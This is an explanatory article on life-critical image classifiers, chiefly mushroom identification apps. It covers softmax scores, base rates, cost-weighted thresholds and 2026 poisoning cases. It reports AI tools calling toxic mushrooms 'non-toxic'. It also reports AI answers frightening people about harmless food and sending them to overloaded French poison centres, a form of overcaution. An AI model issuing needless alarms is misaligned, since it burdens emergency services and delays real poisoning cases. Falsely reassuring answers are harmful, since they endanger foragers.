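# Image classifiers whose errors can kill: mushroom identification, medical diagnosis and food safety

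## How a wrong label becomes an injury

An image classifier is a program that scores a picture against each label in a fixed list and usually reports the label with the highest score. Phones use classifiers to sort holiday photos, hospitals use them to look for disease in scans, and apps use them to suggest names for wild mushrooms that foragers find. Most mistakes do little harm, but some can kill because a person relies on the answer when deciding to eat something or go without treatment. Wild mushrooms are the clearest example, since there are so few checks between identifying a mushroom and eating it.

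### From photograph to meal

The classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers that record the colour at each point. It is nearly always a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose settings its developers have tuned on many labelled pictures. The network turns the grid into one raw number per label, and a final step, softmax, rescales these numbers into decimals that add up to 1. In an example from Google's online course for developers, one photo gets 0.95 for dog, 0.04 for bear, 0.008 for candy and 0.001 each for apple and egg, so the program reports "dog".

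It is safe to read a score of 0.95 for dog as a 95% chance that the animal is a dog only if the right answer is on the list and someone has checked the scores against real results. Google's *Neural networks* explains that softmax gives the probability of each class relative to all the others. Given a photo of a wolf, the program would therefore still divide the full 1.0 among dog, bear, candy, apple and egg. Species identification has the same problem. *Why can't computer vision identify my photo correctly*, from the wildlife-recording site iNaturalist, tells users that their species may not be among the possible suggestions, and that the model has learned typical iNaturalist photos of a species rather than the species itself.

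An app that advises on eating must also look up the top-scoring species and show whether it is edible. This step can discard the most important information. Suppose a photo scores 0.70 for the paddy straw mushroom, which is edible, and 0.25 for the death cap. *Amanita phalloides-Associated Liver Failure* (Kayes and Ho, 2024) reports that people confuse these two species. The app shows "edible", and the user never sees that the scores, taken at face value, gave a one in four chance that the mushroom was a death cap.

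The accuracy of the final label also depends on the person using the app. *Automatic Fungi Recognition* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2022) describes a Danish app that offers volunteers a ranked list of species, with edibility information alongside. On sightings that volunteers submitted through it in 2021, the top suggestion was right 69% of the time. Other users and experts confirmed 93% of the names that volunteers chose after looking through the list. These models are now old, and the team's next network reached 84% without human help. Accuracy varied widely between users. Among those with more than ten records, the share of correct names ranged from 30% to 100%.

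People now also ask general AI assistants about mushrooms and get answers in sentences. *NoteVQA* (2026), a benchmark of real questions from online communities, contains one such answer. It includes a long warning, with advice never to rely solely on apps or photos, but no scores for comparing species. Whatever the format, a person then decides whether to throw the mushroom away, ask someone who knows, or eat it.

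### The error terms, on 1,000 mushrooms

For a system that looks for danger, a *missed danger* (false negative) is a dangerous item labelled safe, and a *false alarm* (false positive) is a safe item labelled dangerous. *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous items that the system labels dangerous. *Specificity* is the share of safe items that it labels safe. The *base rate* is the share of submitted items that are dangerous.

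Base rates for apps are hard to find, but a public laboratory in the Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt inspects foragers' finds and publishes the results. Schiess (2025), in *Pilzkontrollen 2025 durch das Kantonale Laboratorium Basel-Stadt*, reports 473 inspections for the 2025 season. Inspectors found poisonous species in 57 and deadly species in 2. By weight, 26 of 468 kilograms were poisonous, a little over 5%, and the deadly species weighed another 30 grams. The table below uses a base rate of 5% and an invented classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

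| | Flagged as dangerous | Passed as safe | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous mushrooms | 45 | 5 (missed dangers) | 50 |
| Safe mushrooms | 95 (false alarms) | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

This classifier is right 900 times out of 1,000. A program that labelled every mushroom safe would be right 950 times but miss every poisonous one. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is therefore a nearly useless measure of safety when dangerous cases are rare.

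A forager needs a different number, the share of dangerous mushrooms among those the classifier passes as safe. Here it is 5 of 860, or 1 in 172. That share changes with the base rate even if the classifier stays the same. If 200 of the 1,000 mushrooms were dangerous instead of 50, the classifier would miss 20 and pass 720 safe ones, so 1 in 37 of those it passed would be dangerous. Base rates can vary widely between years. The figures for earlier years in *Pilzkontrollen 2024 durch das Kantonale Laboratorium Basel-Stadt* (Gass, 2025) work out to poisonous species in 4% of inspections in 2022 and 23% in 2023. People who take their baskets to an inspector may also have a higher or lower share of dangerous mushrooms than people who use a phone.

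### A wrong tag and a wrong mushroom

If a photo album program files a dog under "bear", the owner, who knows the dog, sees the error at a glance and can correct or ignore it. Filing a bear under "dog" would be no worse. When both errors do about equally little harm, counting right answers is a good way to judge a program.

Mistaking an edible mushroom for a poisonous one wastes food, but the reverse mistake can kill. Gass describes a family who came to the Basel inspectors in September 2024 with several full baskets and a paper bag that held 220 grams of death caps. About 50 grams can kill an adult. Yet ordinary training penalises labelling a death cap as an edible species the same as any other wrong label, and Picek and colleagues point out that the standard training objective ignores the consequences of errors over highly toxic species.

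A forager can't spot a wrong label the way the dog's owner could, because the forager doesn't already know the answer. Google PAIR, a Google group that publishes design advice for AI products, calls mistakes that neither the system nor the user detects "background errors". Its example is a false search result that the user cannot recognise as false. Tasting the mushroom doesn't expose the error either. During an outbreak, the California Department of Public Health warned in *Severe, Potentially Fatal Liver Damage in Children and Adults* (2025) that nobody can tell death caps from safe varieties by taste, and that boiling, cooking or drying does not remove the toxin. *Toxic tales from daily life at the Tox*, by the Swiss poison centre Tox Info Suisse, reports that even callers who already have symptoms often say they noticed no peculiar taste.

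### Why the warning comes too late

The owner of a photo album can correct a wrong tag years later, but someone who eats something harmful because of a wrong label has only a short time to undo the mistake. That time has usually passed before they know about it.

Amatoxins are the poisons in the death cap (*Amanita phalloides*) and some of its relatives. They block RNA polymerase II, the enzyme that copies a cell's genes into the messenger RNA it needs to build proteins, and a cell that cannot build proteins dies. They damage the liver most. Kayes and Ho explain that the liver is the first organ the toxin reaches after leaving the gut, and that about 60% of the absorbed α-amanitin, the most abundant amatoxin, passes into the bile and then returns to the liver.

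Symptoms of amatoxin poisoning generally take six hours or more to appear, although laboratories can detect the toxin in urine 90 to 120 minutes after the meal. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues, 2026) puts the average delay at eight to ten hours, with rare cases of 24 to 36. The first symptoms are vomiting, cramps and watery diarrhoea, much like an ordinary stomach bug. The patient then seems to recover, but the liver damage continues. Kayes and Ho place this apparent recovery at 36 to 48 hours after the meal, while O'Malley and O'Malley (2025), in *Mushroom Poisoning*, write that the first symptoms abate for a few days. In one poisoned child in Wuhan, liver enzymes in the blood rose from about 1.5 times to 10 times the normal level overnight, as People's Daily Health reported in *一家三口AI识菇中毒，4岁女童进PICU* (2026). According to the California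 Department of Public Health, severe cases can reach irreversible liver failure within 48 to 96 hours of the meal.

Doctors can miss the poisoning as well. Dimitrova and colleagues note that patients often fail to connect the illness with something they ate a day or two earlier, and that a hospital may mistake it for gastroenteritis and send them home. *Amanita Species Mushroom Poisonings* (Brandecker, Hayman and colleagues, 2026) documents 39 cases in northern California between November 2025 and March 2026, including a man who went home with that diagnosis, came back the next day and later died. Four of the 39 patients died and three needed a liver transplant. By 22 May, the California Department of Public Health (2026) had counted 50 poisonings in the state, and the number of deaths was still four. The usual death rate, even with treatment, is 10% to 20%.

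Treatment for amatoxin poisoning also works best early. Kayes and Ho write that washing out the stomach works best within an hour of eating. The California department advises against it altogether, because the gut has absorbed the toxin hours before anyone feels ill. Silibinin, the drug the department prefers, appears to work best within 24 hours of the meal. Brandecker and colleagues write that US hospitals do not routinely stock it and that the Food and Drug Administration has not approved any treatment for amatoxin poisoning.

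Feeling well soon after a meal is poor evidence that the classifier was right, because a user who has eaten death caps still feels well five hours later. Tox Info Suisse lists the small test bite among its dangerous myths for this reason. The AI answer in *NoteVQA* recommends trying a small amount first to look for individual reactions, which is sensible when the mushroom's identity is already certain but does not test the identification. O'Malley and O'Malley write that species causing symptoms within two hours are generally less dangerous than those that take more than five. A developer who relied on complaints to find errors would therefore hear about upset stomachs quickly, but about liver failure late or never.

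### How much evidence "edible" should require

If experience corrects the error too late, the caution has to come before the label appears. In the 1950s, philosophers of science asked how much caution scientists need before accepting a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, starts from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be. In his examples from factory inspection, we would demand a high degree of confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, but less before accepting that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is sound. He adds that statistical tests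 involve the same choice, because somebody has to pick the level of risk, and the customary 5% has no rigid theoretical basis.

Rudner argued that scientists can't avoid value judgements by working out the probability and leaving others to decide whether it is high enough. To determine that the probability is *p* is to accept the hypothesis that it is *p*, and he had already argued that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement.

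In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Richard Jeffrey grants that scientists must make value judgements if they accept hypotheses, and concludes that they should not accept hypotheses. He argues that they cannot list every use a hypothesis will have. A physician about to inoculate a child and a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey may both need to know whether a batch of vaccine is free from active polio virus, and a probability good enough for the monkey may be too low for the child. Accepting or rejecting the hypothesis once for all would be wrong for one of them. Applying the standard for the gravest use doesn't solve this, because it is too high for every other use. Jeffrey would give both people the same probability and let each decide, or make a separate decision for each use.

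He illustrates the decision with a skater at a frozen lake. Suppose the skater believes four times as strongly that the ice will hold as that it will break, and that an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad. Multiplying each outcome's value by the strength of belief in it gives 4 × 1 for skating and 1 × (−1) for a soaking, a total of 3. Staying ashore scores 0, so the skater should go. If falling in were ten times as bad, the total would be 4 − 10 = −6, and the skater should stay ashore even though the ice is just as thick.

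Jeffrey admitted that his position had serious difficulties. It presupposes a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to put into practice, and looks nothing like science as people ordinarily think of it. Physics books, for example, list Maxwell's equations without a degree of confirmation. He counted Rudner's rejoinder among the weightiest objections to his view, but replied that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other kind. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, then rebuilds it for scientists who advise policymakers, partly on the difference between private and public decisions.

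If Rudner's argument applies to identification apps, an app should need far stronger evidence to show "edible" than to show "beagle". The developer should also state how much stronger, and why, because Rudner thought objectivity lay in being precise about such judgements. A developer who just reports the top label is also judging, probably without noticing, that all wrong labels are equally bad.

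Under Jeffrey's approach, the app would show the probability that the mushroom is poisonous and leave the decision to the user, who knows whether they will record the mushroom or eat it. A volunteer recording species and a forager planning dinner correspond to the vet and the physician in his example. His other option is to make a separate decision for each use. The app could then use the same scores to give the volunteer its best guess but not tell the forager that the mushroom is edible.

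Rudner's argument is stronger than Jeffrey's for an app that displays edibility. Jeffrey's objection depends on not knowing what people will do with a hypothesis, and he concedes that the intended action is clear in industrial quality control. It is also clear here, because people use the label "edible" to decide whether to eat a mushroom. Jeffrey's remedy of reporting probabilities requires trustworthy ones, and a softmax score is not yet a trustworthy probability because it only compares the species on a list with one another. Rudner's reply to those who would only report probabilities applies here, since a developer who displays "3% chance of death cap" is vouching for the 3%. But Jeffrey is right that a single word leaves out information the user needs, because many people who would cook a mushroom labeled "edible" would not cook it if they saw that 3%.

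## Poisonings after an AI identification, and what the counts show

News reports from 2026 describe several people who ate poisonous mushrooms after an AI tool identified them as safe. Most of the reports don't name the tool or give its exact answer. In France, doctors and journalists also blamed AI for a sharp rise in mushroom poisonings that autumn. The evidence for that claim is weaker, because French counts rose and fell just as steeply in the years before ChatGPT. Meanwhile, French poison centres were struggling with calls from people whom AI answers had frightened about harmless food.

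### The individual cases

In 2026, a family of three from Wuhan picked mushrooms that looked like *jizong*, an edible kind, while walking in the hills. They checked them with an AI identification tool and cooked them after it identified them as "non-toxic", 长江日报 (Changjiang Daily) reported in *被AI识别为“无毒”后，一家三口吃下剧毒蘑菇，9岁男孩生死抢救8天* (2026). All three vomited soon after the meal. The mother gave her nine-year-old son salt water to make him vomit more, and he felt well enough to go to bed. Before dawn they were all vomiting again and went to hospital, and by the afternoon the boy was in intensive care with amatoxin poisoning. He developed acute liver failure, which affected his brain and left fluid in his chest and abdomen. He recovered after eight days of treatment.

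According to People's Daily Health, the parents described themselves as experienced pickers who had photographed the mushrooms only as a precaution. Their son's liver enzymes peaked at more than 100 times the normal level. Doctors filtered his blood and exchanged his plasma, and the enzymes began to fall on the third day.

These two accounts differ about the AI's answer. 长江日报 reports that the tool returned "non-toxic", while People's Daily Health reports only that it gave no warning of poison. These are different faults, which a developer would fix in different ways. Neither account names the tool, so it could have been a mushroom app or a general assistant. 新浪网 (Sina), in *AI判定蘑菇有没有毒靠谱吗？* (2026), identifies the mushroom as *Amanita fuliginea*, a relative of the death cap, but the other two accounts name no species. Reports also conflict about the child's age and sex. The People's Daily Health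 headline describes a four-year-old girl, but its text describes a nine-year-old boy, and a later Sina article also describes a girl, so anyone counting cases from news stories could easily count two children.

That later article, 新浪网's *AI识别野生蘑菇“无毒” 浙江男子吃完进ICU，肌酸激酶28771U/L，AI识菇到底靠不靠谱？* (2026), is mainly about a man in Zhuji, in Zhejiang province. In August 2026 he picked mushrooms near his home and ate them at midday after an AI image-recognition feature labelled them "non-toxic". By five in the afternoon he had watery diarrhoea, followed by aching arms and a loss of strength. Doctors found acute kidney failure and rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that releases its contents into the blood. His level of creatine kinase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle, was almost 100 times the upper limit of normal. He spent time in intensive care and recovered. The article does not name the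 mushroom species or the AI tool. It is a weak source because it summarises another outlet's video report and carries a notice that AI wrote it.

When reporters later showed an AI assistant five wild mushrooms, it misidentified two but advised against eating any of them. This was much more cautious than the answer the man described, but nobody can explain the difference without knowing which tool he used and how he asked.

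In one Chinese case, the product is publicly known. *AI辨菇，当心一键中毒* (董, 2026), a newspaper commentary from June, discusses reports that Doubao, a popular Chinese chatbot, misjudged a mushroom and that the user fell ill. A vice-president of Douyin Group responded that AI was still developing and that its answers on personal safety were for reference only. The commentary doesn't give the species or the patient's symptoms.

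The best evidence of app errors comes from France, where poison centres can send photographs of a suspect meal to a network of expert mycologists. The national health and safety agency, Anses, reviews the cases each year. Its *Surveillance saisonnière des intoxications accidentelles par des champignons en France métropolitaine* (2023) covers July to December 2022 and includes 30 people who fell ill after 19 meals for which someone had used a smartphone app to identify the mushrooms.

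Anses had both the app's answer and an expert's identification for only three of those 19 meals. In one, the app had mistaken a poisonous lepiota for an edible parasol mushroom. In another, it had mistaken the poisonous livid entoloma for an edible fairy ring mushroom. In the third, it had correctly identified a clouded funnel, which is edible only when well cooked. Experts identified the mushrooms in five more meals, but the app's answers were unknown. Three of those five meals contained toxic species, including death caps in one. Anses had only the app's answer for two meals, and neither the app's answer nor an expert's identification for the other nine.

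Two of the 19 meals involved a confirmed app error. The true number is probably higher, since three other meals contained toxic species and the users presumably didn't eat them against the app's advice. But illness after using an app does not prove that the app was wrong.

### A rise of the usual size

In October 2026, the poison centre in Bordeaux recorded 211 mushroom poisonings in Nouvelle-Aquitaine, up from 74 in October 2025. Leduc (2026), in *Cueillette de champignons*, reported these numbers under a headline blaming AI, and added that the head of the centre, Magali Labadie, wants people to stop using apps altogether to check a harvest. Service-Public's *Mushroom picking* (2026), a page on the French government's information site, gives Anses's national count of nearly 500 poisonings in September and more than 200 in the first weeks of October. Landais (2026), in *700 intoxications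 aux champignons depuis septembre*, combined these two figures under a headline telling readers not to ask ChatGPT whether their mushrooms were edible. Yang (2026), in *Why AI might be behind a surge in cases of mushroom poisoning*, wrote more cautiously that French specialists suspect AI.

September 2026 was worse than the year before. In 2025, cases took from 1 July to late September to reach about 500, according to The Connexion's *Wild mushroom poisoning on increase in France* (2025). Over a longer period, though, 2026 looks less unusual. The table gives the Anses review's counts for July to December of each year.

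| Year | September | October | July–December | Serious cases | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 38 | 271 | 607 | 11 | 0 |
| 2017 | 493 | 529 | 1,386 | 41 | 2 |
| 2018 | 221 | 293 | 1,125 | 24 | 1 |
| 2019 | 124 | 1,157 | 2,025 | 27 | 3 |
| 2020 | 195 | 764 | 1,365 | 34 | 5 |
| 2021 | 132 | 603 | 1,340 | 41 | 4 |
| 2022 | 380 | 1,018 | 1,923 | 37 | 2 |

The national count for September 2026 is about the same as for September 2017. No chatbot was advising French foragers in 2018 or 2019, yet the count almost quadrupled from October 2018 to October 2019, a bigger jump than the one in Bordeaux.

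The Bordeaux figure also looks high partly because the earlier count of 74 was low. Nouvelle-Aquitaine accounted for about 17% of the poisonous meals in the 2022 review. If it had the same share of poisoned people every October, it would have had roughly 170 cases in October 2022 and 195 in October 2019. By this rough estimate, 211 cases would be high for an October but similar to what the region had seen before, and the 74 would be unusually low.

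Weather is the obvious cause of such swings. Mushrooms need moisture and mild temperatures, and more people go out to pick them when they are plentiful. When French poisonings doubled in the late summer of 2023, Euronews (2023) attributed the rise to rain, which had brought the picking season forward. To separate the effect of AI from the effect of a good season, we would need to know how many mushrooms grew in 2026 and how many people picked them. The reports that blame AI give neither figure. Anses may provide some of this information, but its review of the 2026 season is unlikely to appear before 2027, since it published its review of the 2024 season during 2025, according to its *Toxicovigilance Rapport d’activité 2025* (2026).

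### How much of it could be AI?

If AI caused the whole rise in Bordeaux, about two thirds of the patients (137 of 211) would have stayed well without an AI answer. In the 2022 Anses review, an app had played a part in 19 (3%) of the 660 meals for which centres knew how the pickers had identified their mushrooms. People use AI far more now, so the share has probably grown, but it would have to have reached about two thirds to explain the whole rise. Leduc doesn't report how many of the 211 used an app, and Service-Public says only "in some cases".

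A poison centre could settle much of this by asking every caller whether they had used an app or a chatbot, which one, and what identification it gave. In October 2022, French centres began asking people with symptoms how they had identified their mushrooms, and staff used existing files to fill in the answers for cases from earlier that season. Anses counted six app users in 2021 and 30 in 2022, but it introduced the questionnaire between the two counts, so some of the increase may be due to the new questions.

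The same data show why a count of app users can't measure how dangerous apps are. In 2022, pharmacists had checked the mushrooms in 31 of the meals that made people ill, and mycologists from local associations had checked those in 14. Pharmacists may have checked many more baskets than apps did, and the data don't include how many baskets each method passed safely, so these counts can't establish that pharmacists are more dangerous. An app that named every species correctly would also not have prevented many of the illnesses. Experts identified the mushrooms in 377 meals, and 202 of those meals contained only edible species, which can still make people ill if they are old, badly stored or undercooked.

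It is even harder to know what people would have done without AI. For 494 of the 660 meals, about three quarters, the pickers had not had the mushrooms identified at all. If people like them now ask a chatbot, even a mediocre one might stop some of them from eating poisonous mushrooms, and those people never appear in a poison centre's records because they don't fall ill. But AI does harm if it replaces a pharmacist's check, or persuades cautious people to eat mushrooms they would have thrown away. The parents in the Wuhan family trusted their own experience, so they might have eaten the mushrooms anyway. But they did check, which suggests that a clear warning could have stopped them.

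AI could also raise the count without causing more poisonings. Anses counts people who had symptoms after eating mushrooms only if someone contacted a poison centre about them. Someone with a mild stomach upset who would once have waited for it to pass may now ask a chatbot, ring the centre on its advice and be counted. Calls of all kinds to the Bordeaux centre rose by 51% in July and August 2026. If mild mushroom cases had become more likely to reach the centre by the same proportion, the 74 cases of October 2025 would have become about 112 with no change in what people ate. That would account for more than a quarter of the rise.

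Serious cases are a better guide than total poisonings, since people with liver failure go to hospital whether or not a chatbot advises it. In the French data, serious cases hardly follow the total. The year with the most poisonings, 2019, had only 27 serious cases, while 2021 had a third fewer poisonings and 41 serious cases. Similarly, the number of patients in China reached a six-year high of more than 2,100 in 2025, but deaths were the lowest of that period, according to Whitworth (2026), *China records spike in mushroom poisoning cases with more than 2,100 patients*. Either more reporting of mild cases or better treatment would produce that pattern.

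Deaths can also be wrongly linked to apps. The Connexion (2023) wrote that apps were implicated in 30 French poisonings in 2022 "and in two cases people died", which a reader could take to mean that two app users died. Anses connects neither death with an app. Both patients believed they had edible field mushrooms or a closely related species, and neither had a photograph from which an expert could identify the species. In November 2026, at the height of the concern about AI, a 27-year-old woman died in Montpellier after eating morels. The morels came from a shop, according to Allo Docteurs' *Une femme de 27 ans meurt après avoir consommé des morilles* (2026), so no forager's app was involved.

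The United States had thousands of mushroom poisonings a year before chatbots existed. *Mushrooming Risk* (Claypool, 2024), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, cites national poison-centre data with 133,700 poisonings, of which about 700 did significant harm and 52, or about one in 2,600, were fatal. Claypool dates these to 1999–2019 but gives an average of 7,428 a year, which fits 18 years rather than 21. The report also states that people who relied solely on AI have ended up in hospital. Even a few dozen such cases a year would barely change a total of that size, so national counts could not show whether the problem exists.

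It is therefore reasonable to believe that AI tools have contributed to some poisonings, but not that they explain the whole French rise. The official advice is the same whatever their share. Service-Public relays Anses's advice not to rely on a recognition app to decide what to eat, because the risk of error is high, and to take any doubtful mushroom to a pharmacist or a mycology association. It also recommends keeping species apart, cooking them thoroughly, never giving foraged mushrooms to young children, and photographing the harvest before cooking it. The photograph helps doctors choose a treatment, and would also help anyone checking whether an app was wrong. In 2022, centres had a picture for fewer than half of the foraged meals, and experts could name the mushrooms in 80% of the meals with a picture.

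### When the AI answer is too alarming

Claypool's report describes the author's own false alarm. In 2019, Claypool picked honey mushrooms, an edible species, after identifying them with books, websites and iNaturalist's Seek app, and ate them. With a slightly upset stomach, Claypool read about the deadly galerina, a lookalike that contains amatoxins, then became dizzy, fell over and called an ambulance. Claypool was feeling better by the time it arrived. The mushrooms had probably been undercooked, and panic caused the other symptoms.

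One such call leads to an ambulance trip. In 2026 French poison centres received thousands of them, mostly about ordinary food. Noovo Info's *Manger du moisi, c'est grave?* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes a caller to the Paris centre who asked whether a yogurt was safe a day past its date, and another who had found a slug in a salad. Jérôme Langrand, who runs the centre, dates the surge to 23 July, when Google introduced AI-written summaries in its French search results. In at least half of the calls, people mention that they have consulted Google or ChatGPT. Some apologise for calling about something they thought trivial, and explain that the AI frightened them and gave them the number.

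In July and August, calls to toxicology centres rose by 22% in Toulouse, 33% in Lyon, 51% in Bordeaux and 78% in Marseille. By November, calls in Marseille were 140% above their earlier level, according to Katharina Von Fabeck, who heads the centre there. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT напугал, Google перестраховался, врачи не справляются. ИИ перегрузил токсикологические центры Франции*, reports that the Marseille centre receives about 200 calls a day.

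AI is a more convincing explanation for the rise in calls than for the mushroom poisonings. Calls jumped in several cities within weeks of a known change, and callers mention AI. Langrand's figures also match each other. When calls double, half of them are extra, and about half of the callers had consulted Google or a chatbot. Some of those people would have called anyway, so the match is not proof. The mushroom season can't explain much of the increase, because some 700 cases between the start of September and mid-October, shared among eight centres, come to about two a day for each.

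Unlike throwing away a good mushroom, calling a poison centre needlessly can harm other people. The Marseille centre receives 40 calls an hour in the evenings, and at night a single member of staff answers the phone. Emergency doctors use the same line when a patient in a coma needs an antidote, and Von Fabeck warned AFP that waiting could have grave consequences for such patients. Two doctors have already left the Paris centre's rota. On 14 October the association of French poison centres asked the health ministry for an extra €2 million a year.

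The centres also wrote to Google, Mistral AI and the makers of ChatGPT and Claude to ask for better answers, but had received no reply by late November. Telling users to call a poison centre looks safe to a developer, since the company takes no risk and doesn't pay for the call. If a tool gave this advice about every food, it would never miss a danger, but the centres couldn't find the real poisonings among all the calls.

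Antipov reports that doctors are reluctant to discourage calls because they might miss a real poisoning. One idea under discussion is a recorded message asking people without symptoms to call back during office hours. That would be sensible for the yogurt, but someone who has just eaten death caps also has no symptoms, and would lose the most useful hours for treatment by waiting.

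## Weighing the two errors and setting the threshold

Missed dangers and false alarms both do harm, so anyone who builds an identification app has to decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed danger. That number, the *cost ratio*, determines the *threshold*, which is the probability of danger above which the app should not call a mushroom safe. A cost ratio of 100 gives a threshold of about 1%, while ordinary training in effect uses 50%. A mushroom-recognition competition used a ratio of 100 to score programs in 2023 and 2024. Two teams more than halved their penalty for confusing poisonous and edible species by changing only how their programs picked the final answer.

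### From two costs to one threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a mushroom is dangerous, *M* the cost of a missed danger and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If the app calls the mushroom safe, harm follows only if it is dangerous, so the expected cost (the cost of the error multiplied by its probability) is *p* × *M*. If the app calls it dangerous, the user loses something only if it is safe, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*. "Safe" is the cheaper answer when

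*p* × *M* < (1 − *p*) × *F*

Moving every term with *p* to the left gives *p* × (*F* + *M*) < *F*, and dividing by the bracket gives the rule:

*p* < *F* / (*F* + *M*)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this threshold for any choice between two labels, including cases where right answers also have costs. Each error then counts for its cost minus the cost of the right answer to the same case. Two possible answers and two true states give four costs, but the threshold depends only on *R*, the ratio of the net cost of a missed danger to that of a false alarm. The threshold is 1 / (1 + *R*).

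| Cost ratio | Highest probability of danger at which "safe" is the better answer |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

Developers who never consider how bad each error is end up in the top row. Standard learning methods maximize the number of right answers, and Elkan points out that with two labels this amounts to a threshold of 50%. When one error is worse than the other, the best answer can be one that is probably false. For example, a bank can rationally refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent one would cost it much more than annoying a customer.

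Outcomes can be measured in money, wasted time or the severity of an illness, but all of them must be measured from the same starting point. Elkan recommends using the person's situation before the decision. A forager who throws a mushroom away is no better or worse off than before, so that outcome counts as 0. A good meal might count as +1 and a poisoning as −100. Eating is then worthwhile if (1 − *p*) × 1 is more than *p* × 100, which gives the same threshold of 1 in 101.

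A false alarm makes the forager miss a meal. If it also prompts a frightened call to a busy poison centre, *F* goes up and the cost ratio comes down. A developer who treats false alarms as harmless will set the threshold too low.

### A mushroom that is probably edible

Suppose a classifier gives accurate probabilities for a photograph of a mushroom: 80% for one edible species, 12% for another edible species and 8% for several deadly species combined. An app that reports the most likely species will name the first one and label it "edible". It will also show "edible" if it first adds up the probabilities for the two edible species, which total 92%.

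If a poisoning is 100 times as bad as a wasted mushroom, the expected harm is 0.08 × 100 = 8 for calling this mushroom safe and 0.92 × 1 = 0.92 for calling it dangerous. The 8% chance of danger is about eight times the threshold, so the app should not show "edible", even though the mushroom is probably edible. Showing it would be right only if a poisoning were less than 0.92 / 0.08 = 11.5 times as bad as a wasted mushroom.

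The app has to add up the probabilities of the dangerous species before it compares the total with the threshold. If four deadly species had a probability of 2% each, none would look alarming in a ranked list, but the chance that the mushroom was deadly would be 8%.

Using the same cost for every dangerous species is also too crude. Elkan's general rule allows a separate cost for each combination of answer and true label. For each possible answer, the program multiplies each cost by the probability of that label and adds up the results, then picks the answer with the lowest total. Suppose a mushroom has a 0.5% chance of being poisonous and a needless warning has a cost of 1, so the expected cost of warning is 0.995. If the poisonous species causes a day of vomiting and mistaking it for edible has a cost of 50, the expected cost of answering "edible" is 0.25, and "edible" is the better answer.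 If the species is the death cap and the mistake has a cost of 10,000, the expected cost of "edible" is 50, and the program should warn.

### Ten thousand mushrooms

The threshold applies to one mushroom at a time, but a developer also needs to know whether the app does more good than harm overall. Suppose the base rate is again 5%, but the classifier is better than the one in the first section, with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity. Of 10,000 mushrooms, 500 are dangerous, and the classifier misses 25 of them. It raises a false alarm for 190 of the 9,500 safe ones and passes the other 9,310. Users therefore see "edible" 9,335 times, and 25 of those verdicts, about 1 in 370, are wrong.

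Someone who eats 100 mushrooms that the classifier passed, each from a separate find, has almost a one in four chance of eating at least one dangerous one. Whether this is good enough depends on how much worse it is to pass a dangerous mushroom than to reject a safe one. The table compares the classifier with two programs that don't use the photograph.

| | Missed dangers | False alarms | Total cost at a ratio of 100 | Total cost at a ratio of 10,000 |
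| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | 25 | 190 | 2,690 | 250,190 |
| Everything "dangerous" | 0 | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |
| Everything "safe" | 500 | 0 | 50,000 | 5,000,000 |

At a ratio of 100, the classifier is much better than either alternative. At 10,000, its weighted error total is about 26 times that of warning users off every mushroom. The classifier and the blanket warning are equal at a ratio of about 372, because the classifier passes roughly 372 safe mushrooms for each dangerous one it misses. A stricter threshold could improve the classifier's result at the higher ratio. It would pass only the mushrooms rated most likely to be safe, so users would see "edible" less often.

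These calculations also depend on the base rate. Elkan gives a formula for correcting a probability when a classifier moves to a population with a different base rate. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The corrected odds of danger are the classifier's original odds multiplied by the new base-rate odds and divided by the old base-rate odds. Suppose a classifier trained where 5% of mushrooms were dangerous gives one mushroom a 0.8% chance of danger, just under the 1% threshold. If 20% of the mushrooms that users photograph are dangerous, the corrected figure is 3.7%, and the app should not call it edible. The formula assumes that only the proportion of dangerous mushrooms has changed since training, not how dangerous or safe ones look in pictures.

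### Competitions that charged 100 for poison

FungiCLEF was an annual competition in recognising fungi from photographs. It was part of LifeCLEF, a research initiative that runs species identification contests. Teams trained their programs on 295,938 images of 1,604 species from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, a database of sightings that volunteers submit and experts check. The organisers then ran the programs on new observations, each with one or more photographs of a specimen and details such as its habitat and the date.

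LifeCLEF told teams on its task page, *FungiCLEF 2023* (2023), to minimise "the danger to human life". *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2023) explains how the organisers measured that danger. They gave a program 100 penalty points for labelling a poisonous observation as an edible species, 1 point for the reverse, and none for confusing two edible species or two poisonous ones. The score, called the *poison loss* here, is the average penalty per observation, so lower is better. A program that labelled everything poisonous would score just under 1.

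The organisers also scored the same programs with other sets of penalties. One set, for people who record species and care most about new finds, gave 10 points for missing a species absent from the training data, but only 0.1 for wrongly reporting a familiar species as unknown. Using different penalties for different users is close to Jeffrey's suggestion of making a separate decision for each use.

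In 2023, the winning program labelled 5.31% of the poisonous observations as edible. The other three programs in the final evaluation did so for 6.73%, 9.73% and 15.49%. All four labelled between 2% and 2.6% of the edible observations as poisonous. The overview's discussion swaps the two kinds of error in one sentence, but the rates as given here match all four poison losses if about 2.5% of the observations were poisonous.

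The final test had 45,021 observations, so that share works out to about 1,130 poisonous ones. The winner missed an estimated 60 of them and raised about 900 false alarms. The 60 misses accounted for almost 90% of its poison loss.

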